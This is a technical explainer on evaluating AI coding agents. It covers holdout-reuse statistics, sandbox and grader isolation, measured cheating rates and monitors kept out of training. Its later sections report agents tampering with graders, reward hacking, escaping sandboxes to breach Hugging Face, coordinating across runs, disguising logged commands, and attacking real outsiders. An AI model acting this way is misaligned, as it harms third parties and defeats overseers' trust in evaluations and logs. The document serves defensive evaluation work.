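The method relies on differential privacy, a property first developed to protect personal records. With this property, replacing any single item in the data barely changes the probability of any answer, so the analyst can't learn enough about individual test items to fit a model to them. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of the holdout's size.

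The coding company's model has trained on many of the 700 development tasks, so it will nearly always do better on those than on hidden ones, and Thresholdout would keep reporting a difference. For this comparison, the company would need some development tasks that engineers can study but that never enter training.

Neither method can answer unlimited questions from an adversary. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about $n^2$ adaptive questions from an adversary who knows the data's true distribution.

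### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions face the same problem with their public rankings, or leaderboards. Kaggle, the best-known host, limits the rate of submissions and rounds the scores to some extent. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a rule with a mathematical guarantee:

1. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$, for example one percentage point.
2. The organiser scores each submission on the hidden answers.
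3. If the error rate is lower than the participant's published best by more than $\eta$, the leaderboard shows the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
4. Otherwise it shows the old best again.

If a participant's published error is 30%, a submission with 29.4% errors leaves it unchanged, and one with 28.7% lowers it to 29%. This weakens the majority-vote trick, because most sets of random guesses leave the published figure unchanged and the participant can't tell which sets to reverse.

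Blum and Hardt's proof uses the counting argument again. An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, so a short list of the time and size of each improvement describes the whole history. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the leaderboard's error is at most of order $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with $\sqrt{k}$. They also prove that no method can do better than order $(\log k/n)^{1/2}$.

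The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best result so far, not every submission, and it is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 2,000 items and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's theorem gives a margin of about 28 points at 95% confidence, even with the most favourable step size. The practical case for the Ladder depends more on their experiments, which tested a version that sets its own step size and releases a score only after a statistically significant improvement. Under a deliberate attack, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while this version showed only a small bias. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly, so honest participants would have lost little.

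Later work found two weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the test is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when participants have several accounts, the Ladder's guarantee requires a number of test items proportional to the number of accounts. Inside a company, separate teams or parallel agents that share notes are like one participant with many accounts, so they should share a single history of submissions.

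### REUSE: a budget for promotions

The Ladder keeps the best score accurate, but a developer usually wants to know whether each accepted change was an improvement. Sun and colleagues designed a procedure called REUSE for this purpose. The developer chooses $\alpha$, for instance 0.05, and with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every change accepted over the whole process is a real improvement.

The evaluator draws $n$ reserved tasks before the search begins. In each round the proposer, which may be an engineer or an AI agent, submits up to $K$ candidates. It may use development data and past promotion decisions however it likes. REUSE compares each candidate with the current system on the reserved tasks. It returns only which candidate it promoted, if any, and withholds all scores and individual task results.

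The comparison is a paired sign test. Let $n_+$ be the number of tasks that the candidate passes and the current system fails, and $n_-$ the number where the reverse is true. REUSE ignores the tasks on which the two agree. If the candidate is no better, it wins each of the $M=n_++n_-$ disagreements with a probability of at most one half. The chance of at least $n_+$ wins is then at most

$$\pi=P\!\left(\mathrm{Bin}(M,\tfrac12)\ge n_+\right),$$

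and a small $\pi$ is evidence that the candidate is better. Pairing removes the luck that the two systems share. With 2,000 tasks and 10% disagreement, about 200 tasks count. An ordinary test at the 5% level would accept a candidate that won 113 of them.

REUSE has to be stricter, because it makes many comparisons and the proposer learns from each decision. Suppose that $p$ promotions have occurred before round $t$. They could have fallen in any $p$ of the $t-1$ earlier rounds, and each could have chosen any of $K$ candidates. There are therefore $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories. For any fixed history, the next candidates don't depend on the reserved tasks in any other way, so an ordinary test is valid for each. REUSE divides its error budget among all the comparisons that could ever arise:

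$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{K}\cdot\frac{w_t\,v_p}{K^{p}\binom{t-1}{p}},\qquad w_t=\frac{1}{t(t+1)},\qquad v_p=\frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}.$$

The weights $w_t$ correct for repeated testing, and one factor of $K$ corrects for selection within the round. The count of histories, with its own weights $v_p$, corrects for adaptive dependence. Each set of weights sums to at most 1, so the total error never exceeds $\alpha$. By default, REUSE allocates half of each $\delta_{t,p}$ to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

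With $\alpha=0.05$ and $K=8$, the budget in the first round is $0.05\times\frac12\times\frac12\div8$, or about 0.0016, so the candidate now needs to win 123 of the 200 disagreements. By round 100, after three promotions, there are about 80 million possible histories and the budget has fallen to about $4\times10^{-16}$.

Sun and colleagues also derive the smallest true improvement that the test can reliably detect. If $d$ is the share of tasks on which the two systems disagree, it is approximately

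$$\Delta_{\min}=\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}.$$

The following table applies this formula with $\alpha=0.05$ and $d=0.1$. The second row assumes that the developer uses development data to choose one candidate before each query, which allows $K=1$.

| Use of the reserved test | Candidates tested | 200 tasks | 2,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 8 | 8.5 points | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
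| Round 4, after three promotions | 1 | 9.8 points | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Round 100, after three promotions | 8 | Not detectable | 6.0 points | 2.7 points |

The formula is an approximation for large tests and is slightly pessimistic here: 123 wins in round 1 correspond to an observed gain of 2.3 points, not 2.7. One entry in the table is impossible because a system that differs on 10% of tasks can't be more than 10 points better. The table also shows that using the test sparingly lets a developer detect smaller gains. With 2,000 tasks, a developer who has made three promotions in three queries can still detect a gain of about 3 points on the fourth query, while one who has tested eight candidates in each of 99 rounds needs a gain of 6 points.

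This growing strictness is necessary, at least for a broad class of rules that promote whatever exceeds a threshold. Sun and colleagues show this by constructing a proposer that sees only promotion decisions. It attaches a useless change to a small real improvement, so that the promotion is correct but reveals that the useless change happens to raise the score on the reserved tasks. After many such promotions, it combines these useless changes into one candidate with no real gain. That candidate passes unless the threshold has risen enough with the number of earlier promotions. The construction uses graded scores, so it doesn't prove the same result for every pass/fail rule. It does show that returning only decisions isn't enough by itself, because the decisions also carry information.

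The guarantee depends on two conditions that are easy to break. First, the reserved tasks must be independent draws from the kind of work the developer cares about. Results on twenty tasks from one software project tend to be correlated, so they provide less evidence than the formula assumes. Second, the proposer must learn only the decisions. If a colleague mentions that the new version failed on database code, the proposer has information the budget doesn't cover.

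### What the guarantee buys

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a small automated research problem, which was to predict one type of forest cover from a table of geographical measurements. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to an ordinary machine-learning program in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran each method with 30 random seeds, using reserved sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples. They judged each promotion on another 50,000 examples that no method could use.

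With 2,000 reserved examples, the results for four of the eight methods were:

| Method | False promotions / all promotions | Final true improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K: promote the highest scorer if it beats the current system | 75 / 390 | 7.04 points |
| Elite: the same rule, editing one of the four best versions so far | 89 / 429 | 6.72 points |
| PACE-style: paired test at the 5% level for each candidate | 4 / 193 | 6.45 points |
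| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 points |

Elite had the highest share of false promotions, 20.7%, while REUSE had none at either size. Plain best-of-K still finished at practically the same level as REUSE, and with 10,000 examples both methods improved by 7.19 points. False promotions did little lasting harm here because most were small, the worst one under best-of-K lowered performance by 0.89 points, and the search had plenty of rounds to recover.

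The comparison also makes REUSE look slightly better than it is, because some of the credit belongs to its screening of candidates on 20,000 development examples before it used the reserved set. In a later series of runs with the default settings, it queried that set only about four times per run. When Sun and colleagues tried a variant that queried the reserved set in every round, it still made no false promotions, but with 2,000 examples it made only one promotion per run. In another experiment, they weakened the screening by cutting the development set to 500 examples. The process made 6 false promotions in 10 runs without the reserved test, while REUSE, with the test, rejected all 9 bad candidates and accepted 47 good ones. The final performance was again similar, however.

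If a developer cares only about the final system and can easily undo mistakes, this experiment gives little reason to prefer REUSE to best-of-K. The guarantee is more useful when each promotion creates work. Best-of-K made 13 promotions per run and REUSE about 3, so a company that reviews and deploys every accepted version would have far less to do with REUSE. Engineers could also use REUSE's records to see which changes helped, which matters if they want to apply those changes elsewhere.

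REUSE can also certify improvement without another test set. It compares the final system directly with the original on the reserved examples and computes a lower bound on the improvement. This bound averaged 3.10 points with 2,000 examples and 5.33 points with 10,000, and it held in all 60 runs. Best-of-K's own score did not provide such a guarantee, and with 2,000 reserved examples it overstated the final improvement by an average of 0.43 points.

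The results for the PACE-style method suggest that most of the benefit comes from requiring statistical evidence at all. An ordinary paired test, with no correction for reuse, cut the share of false promotions to about 2%. But this test offers no guarantee over a long run, and a more capable proposer might find ways around it.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

For years, researchers have found that heavily used tests hold up better than the worst case described by the theory. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, summarise the two best-known studies, both from 2019. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that the field had used for years. Models scored noticeably lower on the new tests, but improvements on the old tests generally carried over, which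 suggests that adaptive overfitting was not the main cause of the drop. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

A later study, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), also found that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance. However, in a competition to detect the Higgs boson, which had close to 2,000 participants, the team at the top of the public leaderboard fell to eighth place in the final ranking. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

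Researchers have proposed several reasons why overfitting is usually mild. Competing models tend to make similar predictions, so they have fewer distinct chances to score well by luck. Questions with many possible answers are harder to exploit than yes-or-no questions. Bertran and colleagues test another explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for the peculiarities of a test set.

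In one experiment, research agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus worked on eight machine-learning problems for up to several hundred attempts each. The agents could see their scores on a validation set but not the examples in it. Another agent then compressed the winning strategy into at most 32 tokens (fragments of words), and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from only that description and the training data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original score at 38 of 41 points where the first agent had set a new best.

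The researchers also replaced the numerical scores with one bit indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. Agents with this feedback did as well as agents with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight problems. On the five classification problems, their validation scores differed from scores on unseen data by 0.0 to 1.9 points. If this holds more widely, a developer can hide most of a test's output with almost no loss in performance. The agents were apparently choosing between methods that differed greatly in quality, so exact scores added little.

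The result changed when the researchers encouraged cheating by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". For several problems they also used smaller validation sets or added incorrect labels, which made memorisation more rewarding. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Many agents had trained on the validation examples. Fresh agents working from a 128-token description could not reproduce any of these 38 inflated results, and also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints. Trying to reproduce a result from a short description could therefore serve as a check for overfitting.

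These findings are consistent with the false promotions that Sun and colleagues counted. In their experiment too, best-of-K's final score was only slightly inflated, although about one promotion in five was false. A reused test can rank very different methods correctly but still be unreliable for comparing small changes, which are often all that engineers have left to compare late in development.

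The reassuring results also may not apply to the coding company. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples for classification, while the company has 200 gate tasks. Several of their problems were famous, and Claude may have seen them in training. Their standard instructions were neutral, whereas a company that rewards a coding agent for passing a gate gives the agent a reason to look for weaknesses in it.

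### Setting the company's limits

REUSE would be very restrictive for the company. Suppose the company tests one version at a time, and each new version performs differently from the current one on about 20 of the 200 gate tasks. On the first query, the new version would need to beat the current one on 16 of those 20 tasks. By the tenth query, after two promotions, a new version would fail even if it won all 20. The company would need a much larger gate test to use REUSE for routine decisions, and larger tests cost more to build and run.

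A reasonable compromise is to make everyday choices on the development set and send only the most promising version to the gate. For changes that are easy to reverse, the company could use an ordinary paired test and return only the decision, accepting that it will sometimes promote a version that is no better. For releases, it could draw a fresh set of tasks and use it once, which needs no correction for earlier queries. In either case, one person should record every query, including those from abandoned projects and automated agents, because developers learn something about the test even when a version is rejected.

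## Separating the grader and test environment from the system being tested

To repair a bug, the coding company's model needs a computer where it can open files, run commands and install software. The simplest way to test the model is to put the faulty project, the hidden unit tests, the script that runs them and the file that holds the score on that same computer. The model could then tamper with the grader or look up the answers, so limiting what engineers learn from the 200 gate tasks would be of little use.

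Evaluators run agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can read, change and contact. Many sandboxes are containers, which share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it usually takes longer to start but is harder to break out of. With either kind, evaluators still have to check what they put inside the sandbox and which outside services the agent can use.

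### What to keep out of the agent's reach

The agent should receive only the files that an engineer would have at the start of the task, while the solutions and grading code stay on another machine. Copies of these are easy to overlook. CAISI's *Background* describes how agents on SWE-bench Verified searched version histories that still contained information about later states of the code. Deleting the history prevents this, but it also removes information that engineers use to learn why a line of code exists. Deleting only the changes made after the bug report keeps most of that information, but it takes more care because other branches may contain the same changes.

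Grading should start only after the agent has stopped. The company would shut down the agent's processes, copy its changes to a clean machine, add the original tests there and run them. Whatever the agent did to the tests or the test-running software on its own machine then has no effect. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, SWE-bench Verified does part of this by resetting the unit tests before scoring. The agent can still write its own tests while it works. Separate grading needs a second machine for each run, and it can reject a correct repair if the repair depends on a setting that nobody copied.

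A clean machine doesn't protect the grader from attacks by the submitted program. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. The submitted program should therefore run under a restricted account, as in *Multi-step SWE*, and a separate process should compare its output with the expected results.

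Any feedback during the run needs the same care. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library. The agent could send inputs to the hidden original and compare the outputs. It found a way to write files into the original's environment, copied the program, submitted the copy and received reward for doing so. Removing such feedback would make many tasks harder than the real work they represent.

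A standing credential is a password or access token that keeps working after the run ends. An agent that finds one can act with the evaluators' permissions on other systems and may be able to leave it for later runs to find. Evaluators should issue a new token for each run and limit it to one service. This adds administrative work, and tasks such as deploying a program to a cloud service will need disposable accounts.

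Whether to allow network access is harder to decide, because agents have good reasons to use it. In CAISI's tests, they mostly used the internet to install software packages. In cybersecurity tests, they also consulted documentation and, for some cryptography puzzles, a public database of factorised numbers. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, while its cybersecurity tests allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites. An offline agent cannot look up solutions or attack outsiders, but a capable model may fail a task because a library is missing. Evaluators can install the likely packages in advance and check the agent's failed connection attempts for any they missed.

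A machine outside the sandbox should record the agent's commands, so that the agent cannot edit or delete the log. Even an accurate log doesn't always show what a command did. If the agent has replaced the usual test program with one of its own, the log will show an ordinary test run. Separate records of running processes and network connections help catch this. These records take up storage and staff time. They can also contain test questions, so they need the same access limits as the tests.

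Finally, each run should start in a fresh environment. Otherwise one run's notes, downloads or half-finished repairs can help the next, and the runs are no longer independent. Many calculations of a score's margin of error rely on that independence. Evaluators also have to reset shared services such as package caches, which survive when a sandbox is deleted. Starting afresh takes time, and it prevents evaluators from measuring how much an agent benefits from long experience with a project, unless they supply that experience as part of the task.

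### Rules and transcript review

Evaluators can't block every shortcut without also blocking some legitimate methods, so they have to tell the agent which methods they will accept. CAISI found that its instructions were sometimes too strict. For CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known software vulnerabilities, it had forbidden models to look up any further details about the vulnerability, even though human researchers often download a program's source code to study it. The new rule lets agents download source code but not look up published analyses or attack code. CAISI had also intended to require agents to use the specified vulnerability, rather than cause the same damage in some other way, but had left this out of the instructions.

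To enforce its rules, CAISI uses AI models to review the transcripts of test runs, because reading them all by hand takes too long and spot checks miss rare behaviour. It began with overly broad criteria, under which the reviewers flagged every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. Staff then read the flagged passages and refined the criteria. CAISI also used several reviewer models and took disagreement between them as a sign that a rule was unclear. The reviewers were more reliable when they had the intended solution, but giving it to them means evaluators have another copy of the answers to protect.

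Evaluators should publish their test settings even when they don't publish their transcripts. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this only by reading their transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation didn't specify a setting. Differences between the two sets of scores could therefore have come from internet access as well as from the models.

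### How often agents cheat

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of cheating in its cybersecurity tests. The tests ask a model to find a hidden string, called a flag, by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules in order to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the share of runs in which each of the five models tried:

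| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each rate comes from 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Even if all the runs were independent, the margin of error for GPT-5.4 would be about 3 percentage points, so chance could explain its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

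The rates are lower bounds, because AISI counted attempts with an automated monitor that may have missed some. If the monitor caught four out of five cheating runs and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's true rate would be 17.6%. The rates also don't measure how much cheating inflated the scores, because many attempts fail. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge none of those results includes a successful cheat.

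Asking the models was not a reliable alternative, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often presented it as permitted. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model determines when to write any. An evaluator therefore needs a record of what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

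AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it cheats, and suggests that the details of training matter more. But in an earlier experiment that CAISI cites, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly, and more capable models generally cheated more often. Some leading models cheated in most cases. Both results may be right, since cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task.

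In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a benchmark for reward hacking. iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, reported rates over 25 scenarios ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan (2026) gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models, which it describes as having the lowest rates. It lists GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.2 Astra, which may explain the small difference between the two lowest figures. One hacked scenario out of 25 would be 4%, so the lowest figures presumably average several attempts at each scenario.

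These two studies do not show that OpenAI's models went from cheating in 14% of runs to under 1% in five months, because their rates are not comparable. AISI counted attempts to break the rules during ordinary cybersecurity tests, whether or not they worked. Gray Swan built its benchmark to measure how models exploit weak objectives and scoring criteria. A model's rate depends heavily on how many weaknesses it encounters and how hard the honest solution is, and both differ between the two sets of tasks. AISI also tested different models from those in Gray Swan's published figures. To measure a change over time, researchers would have to run old and new models on the same tasks with the same instructions and detection method.

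### Three readings of one test

Cheating made METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 almost impossible to interpret. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half of the time. It expresses the length in hours of work for a skilled person. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths and finds the point where the success rate falls to 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same setup, and its horizon depends on how METR scores those runs:

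| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate far beyond the test's reliable range |

METR's standard rule is to count them as failures, but METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval equals more than five years of full-time work.

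A smaller example explains why no scoring rule can fix this. Suppose that a model attempts 20 long tasks. It solves 6 honestly, fails 4 and cheats successfully on 10. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 60% if the evaluator leaves those runs out. What the evaluator wants to know is how many tasks the model would have solved if cheating had been impossible. If it would have solved $h$ of the 10 tasks on which it cheated, the answer is

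$$\frac{6+h}{20}.$$

The cheating runs contain no direct evidence about $h$, because the model cheated instead of finishing the task. Counting them as failures assumes that $h$ is 0, and counting them as successes assumes that it is 10. Leaving them out assumes that $h$ is 6, meaning that the model would have succeeded as often on the tasks where it cheated as on the others. This is doubtful if models cheat mainly when a task is too hard for them. In METR's case, leaving out the cheating runs also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Even the 30% from counting cheats as failures may be too high, since some of the six apparently honest solutions could be undetected cheats.

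CAISI suggests automatically marking cheating runs as failures when rule-breaking is common. This makes comparisons fairer because models no longer gain from cheating, but it doesn't show what a model could have done honestly. Finding that out requires closing the loopholes and running the affected tasks again. Clearer instructions might also reduce cheating, since METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts influences how often models cheat.

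METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This was a reasonable way to decide, but it meant METR relied on the developer's measurements for something it had set out to measure independently.

### The Hugging Face incident

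In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack and retrieve a flag as proof. OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each run had its own container without direct internet access, but the agents could install software through an internal package service that fetched packages from outside. Many runs used the same credential for this service.

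Agents could upload files to this service as well as download them, so it connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run left a request for a missing file there on 12 May, and others soon began exchanging notes. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity. At the end of June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator access to the service. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

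OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents crashed it. It rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the known flaws and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used leaked credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not link its agents to the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response.

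METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents shared information and divided up work, so their test results were no longer independent measurements.

Broken tasks contributed to the incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI allowed them to work for longer.

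METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could calculate the correct answer to any task. They kept looking for other methods because they expected the grader to check how they had obtained the flag. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the calculated answers would have passed and most of the agents' effort was unnecessary even for cheating. Generating an unpredictable flag for each run would have stopped the agents from calculating the answers, but hiding the answer files would not have.

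OpenAI's investigation concluded that the agents wanted solutions to their tasks from Hugging Face, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. METR had access to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, but there was so much text that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered often unreliable. If METR is right, keeping solutions off the internet would not have removed the motive for the attack. CAISI's suggestion to add scoring checks that the agent doesn't know about would also be riskier, because agents may go looking for them.

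METR and OpenAI also disagree about the logs. METR found that an agent had successfully disguised one command as another in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. The two statements may refer to different records, since OpenAI also reviewed training runs and METR concentrated on the week of the attack. Until that is clear, it seems safer to assume that an agent can falsify a record of its commands if the record depends on software inside the sandbox.

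Flaws in the training environment probably made the failure more likely. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training runs that produced the main model involved, and that training had sometimes rewarded the model for using tools it was not supposed to have. Some of the July agents had trained while the earlier message board existed. A company that isolates its tests but trains its model in poorly isolated environments may be teaching the model to look for gaps in the isolation.

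OpenAI has since removed the package service from these workloads. It now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and limits the network at two independent layers. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and tools from its products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure. Evaluators can't depend on this effect when measuring a model's maximum ability, because such tests often leave out those instructions and tools.

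### Tests on the open internet

A sandbox offers outsiders little protection if the evaluators give the agent open internet access. AISI gave agents this access in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

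No agent escaped from its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems, but one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI could give each run a new virtual machine but could not reset the internet between runs. The 10 runs are therefore not independent, and they provide little evidence of how often an agent would behave this way from a clean start.

In some runs, AISI's instructions accidentally led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. In AISI's earlier study of cheating, a model given an impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI believes that the attempt could have succeeded against weaker security. However, mistakes in the tasks don't fully explain this behaviour, because some agents in the July incident had all the instructions they needed to solve the task honestly.

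Anthropic disclosed similar problems that month. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access for each test and is building monitors that can block an action while the test is running. Many tests could instead use a simulated internet with copies of the sites that agents need. This protects outsiders and can be reset, but a capable model may notice that the simulation is incomplete, and it may behave differently there than on the real internet.

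### An acceptance checklist

The coding company should run these checks before it trusts any result from its gate environment. People who didn't build the environment should run them, with help from an agent whose task is to find weaknesses. They should repeat the checks whenever the tasks, machines or connected services change.

1. Run the intended solution to every task from inside the sandbox, using only what the agent will have. It should pass, and the unrepaired project should fail. Remove or repair any task that cannot be solved.
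2. Search everything the agent can read, including version history, caches and configuration files, for solutions, hidden tests and expected results.
3. Try to predict the answers from the benchmark's published code or from earlier runs. If this works, generate new answers at random for each run.
4. Edit the tests, the test-running software and any visible score file from the agent's account, then submit an incorrect repair. It should still fail.
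5. Submit a program that tries to read the hidden tests or send information back to the agent. It should obtain nothing beyond the feedback that the task allows.
6. List every credential in the environment, and try each one on other services and again after the run has ended. All of these attempts should fail.
7. Try to reach an unapproved website directly, and then through every service that the sandbox can contact. Treat a package service as an internet connection until these attempts have failed.
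8. Leave a message in one run and look for it from a second run at the same time and a third run afterwards. Neither should be able to find it.
9. Run a program under a misleading name and try to delete the record. The outside logs should show what actually ran.
10. Trigger an alert without warning the person on duty. That person should have the authority to stop every run, and should do so if the cause remains unclear after a fixed time.
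11. Compare the written rules with the ones that the environment and reviewers enforce, and record the network settings alongside the scores.
12. Have reviewers read a sample of transcripts from a trial run, including every pass that differs from the intended solution. If they find cheating, close the loophole and run the affected tasks again before using the score.

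## Keeping safety monitors out of the training signal

The coding company's monitor searches the model's command history for attempts to edit the tests. The company can use the monitor's verdicts in training by lowering the reward for every flagged attempt, or it can keep them out of training and reject any finished version that the monitor flags too often. A monitor used only in the second way is a *held-out monitor*, because its verdicts never train the model it watches. Running a monitor on a separate machine doesn't make it safe to use in training, because the model can learn what the monitor misses from the rewards alone. In the Qwen Team's experiment, for example, part of the apparent drop in shortcuts may have been shortcuts that the monitor no longer recognised.

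### Selecting with a monitor and training on it

Suppose that the company could train 1,000 candidate models, and that 20% of them would be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The monitor flags 80% of the misaligned candidates and 5% of the others. If the company discards every flagged candidate, 40 misaligned and 760 sound ones remain, so 5% of those that pass are misaligned. In general, if $m$ is the share of misaligned candidates, $t$ the share of them that the monitor flags and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the misaligned share among those that pass is

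$$\frac{m(1-t)}{m(1-t)+(1-m)(1-f)}.$$

Now suppose the company trains the candidates against the monitor. If the same number are misaligned but the monitor catches only 10% of them, 180 misaligned candidates pass. Their share of the passing candidates rises to about 19%, so the company does little better than it would without a monitor.

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that using a misalignment test to validate models differs in kind from training against it. In MacDermott's example, 90% of training ideas produce a misaligned model, and the test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. However, a small change to any misaligned model that fails would make it pass. A developer who discards each failure and tries another idea ends up with an aligned model half of the time. A developer who adds the test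 to the training objective probably gets one only 10% of the time, since training can find the small change. MacDermott admits that the 10% figure is a judgement about how training behaves and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

The essay illustrates the difference with a donor who wants to give money to a French speaker. The donor can stop strangers and ask them to translate a phrase. If the donor advertises the phrase and the prize beforehand, people who speak no French will look up the translation.

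Discarding models is expensive, however. Only 18% of the candidates in MacDermott's example would pass, so the developer would need between five and six complete training runs on average. The calculation also assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently. A reader of the essay objected that alignment may instead be easy, so that most ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all of the company's candidates are misaligned and an 80% chance that none are. If the first candidate passes the monitor, the chance that it is misaligned is still 5%. But if three candidates fail and the fourth passes, the fourth is more than 99% likely to be misaligned, because three false alarms in a row would be very unlikely. The company therefore has to count the rejected candidates as evidence about the one that passed.

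Developers also usually read the failures, change the training data and run the test again, rather than retrying at random, so later candidates depend on the monitor's earlier verdicts. If two rounds of such changes reduced the detection rate from 80% to 60% and then to 40%, without making any candidate better aligned, the misaligned share of candidates that pass would rise from 5% to 9.5% and then to 13.6%. MacDermott accepts that real validation works partly like this, but considers it much closer to random retrying than to training. How close it is depends on what the engineers see. They learn very little from a bare rejection, but if they can read the flagged transcripts, they may be able to remove the signs of misbehaviour without removing its cause.

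### When training on one monitor affects another

A natural compromise is to train against one monitor and hold back another. This works only if the held-back monitor stays reliable, but training against one monitor can change the reliability of another, an effect called *feedback spillover*.

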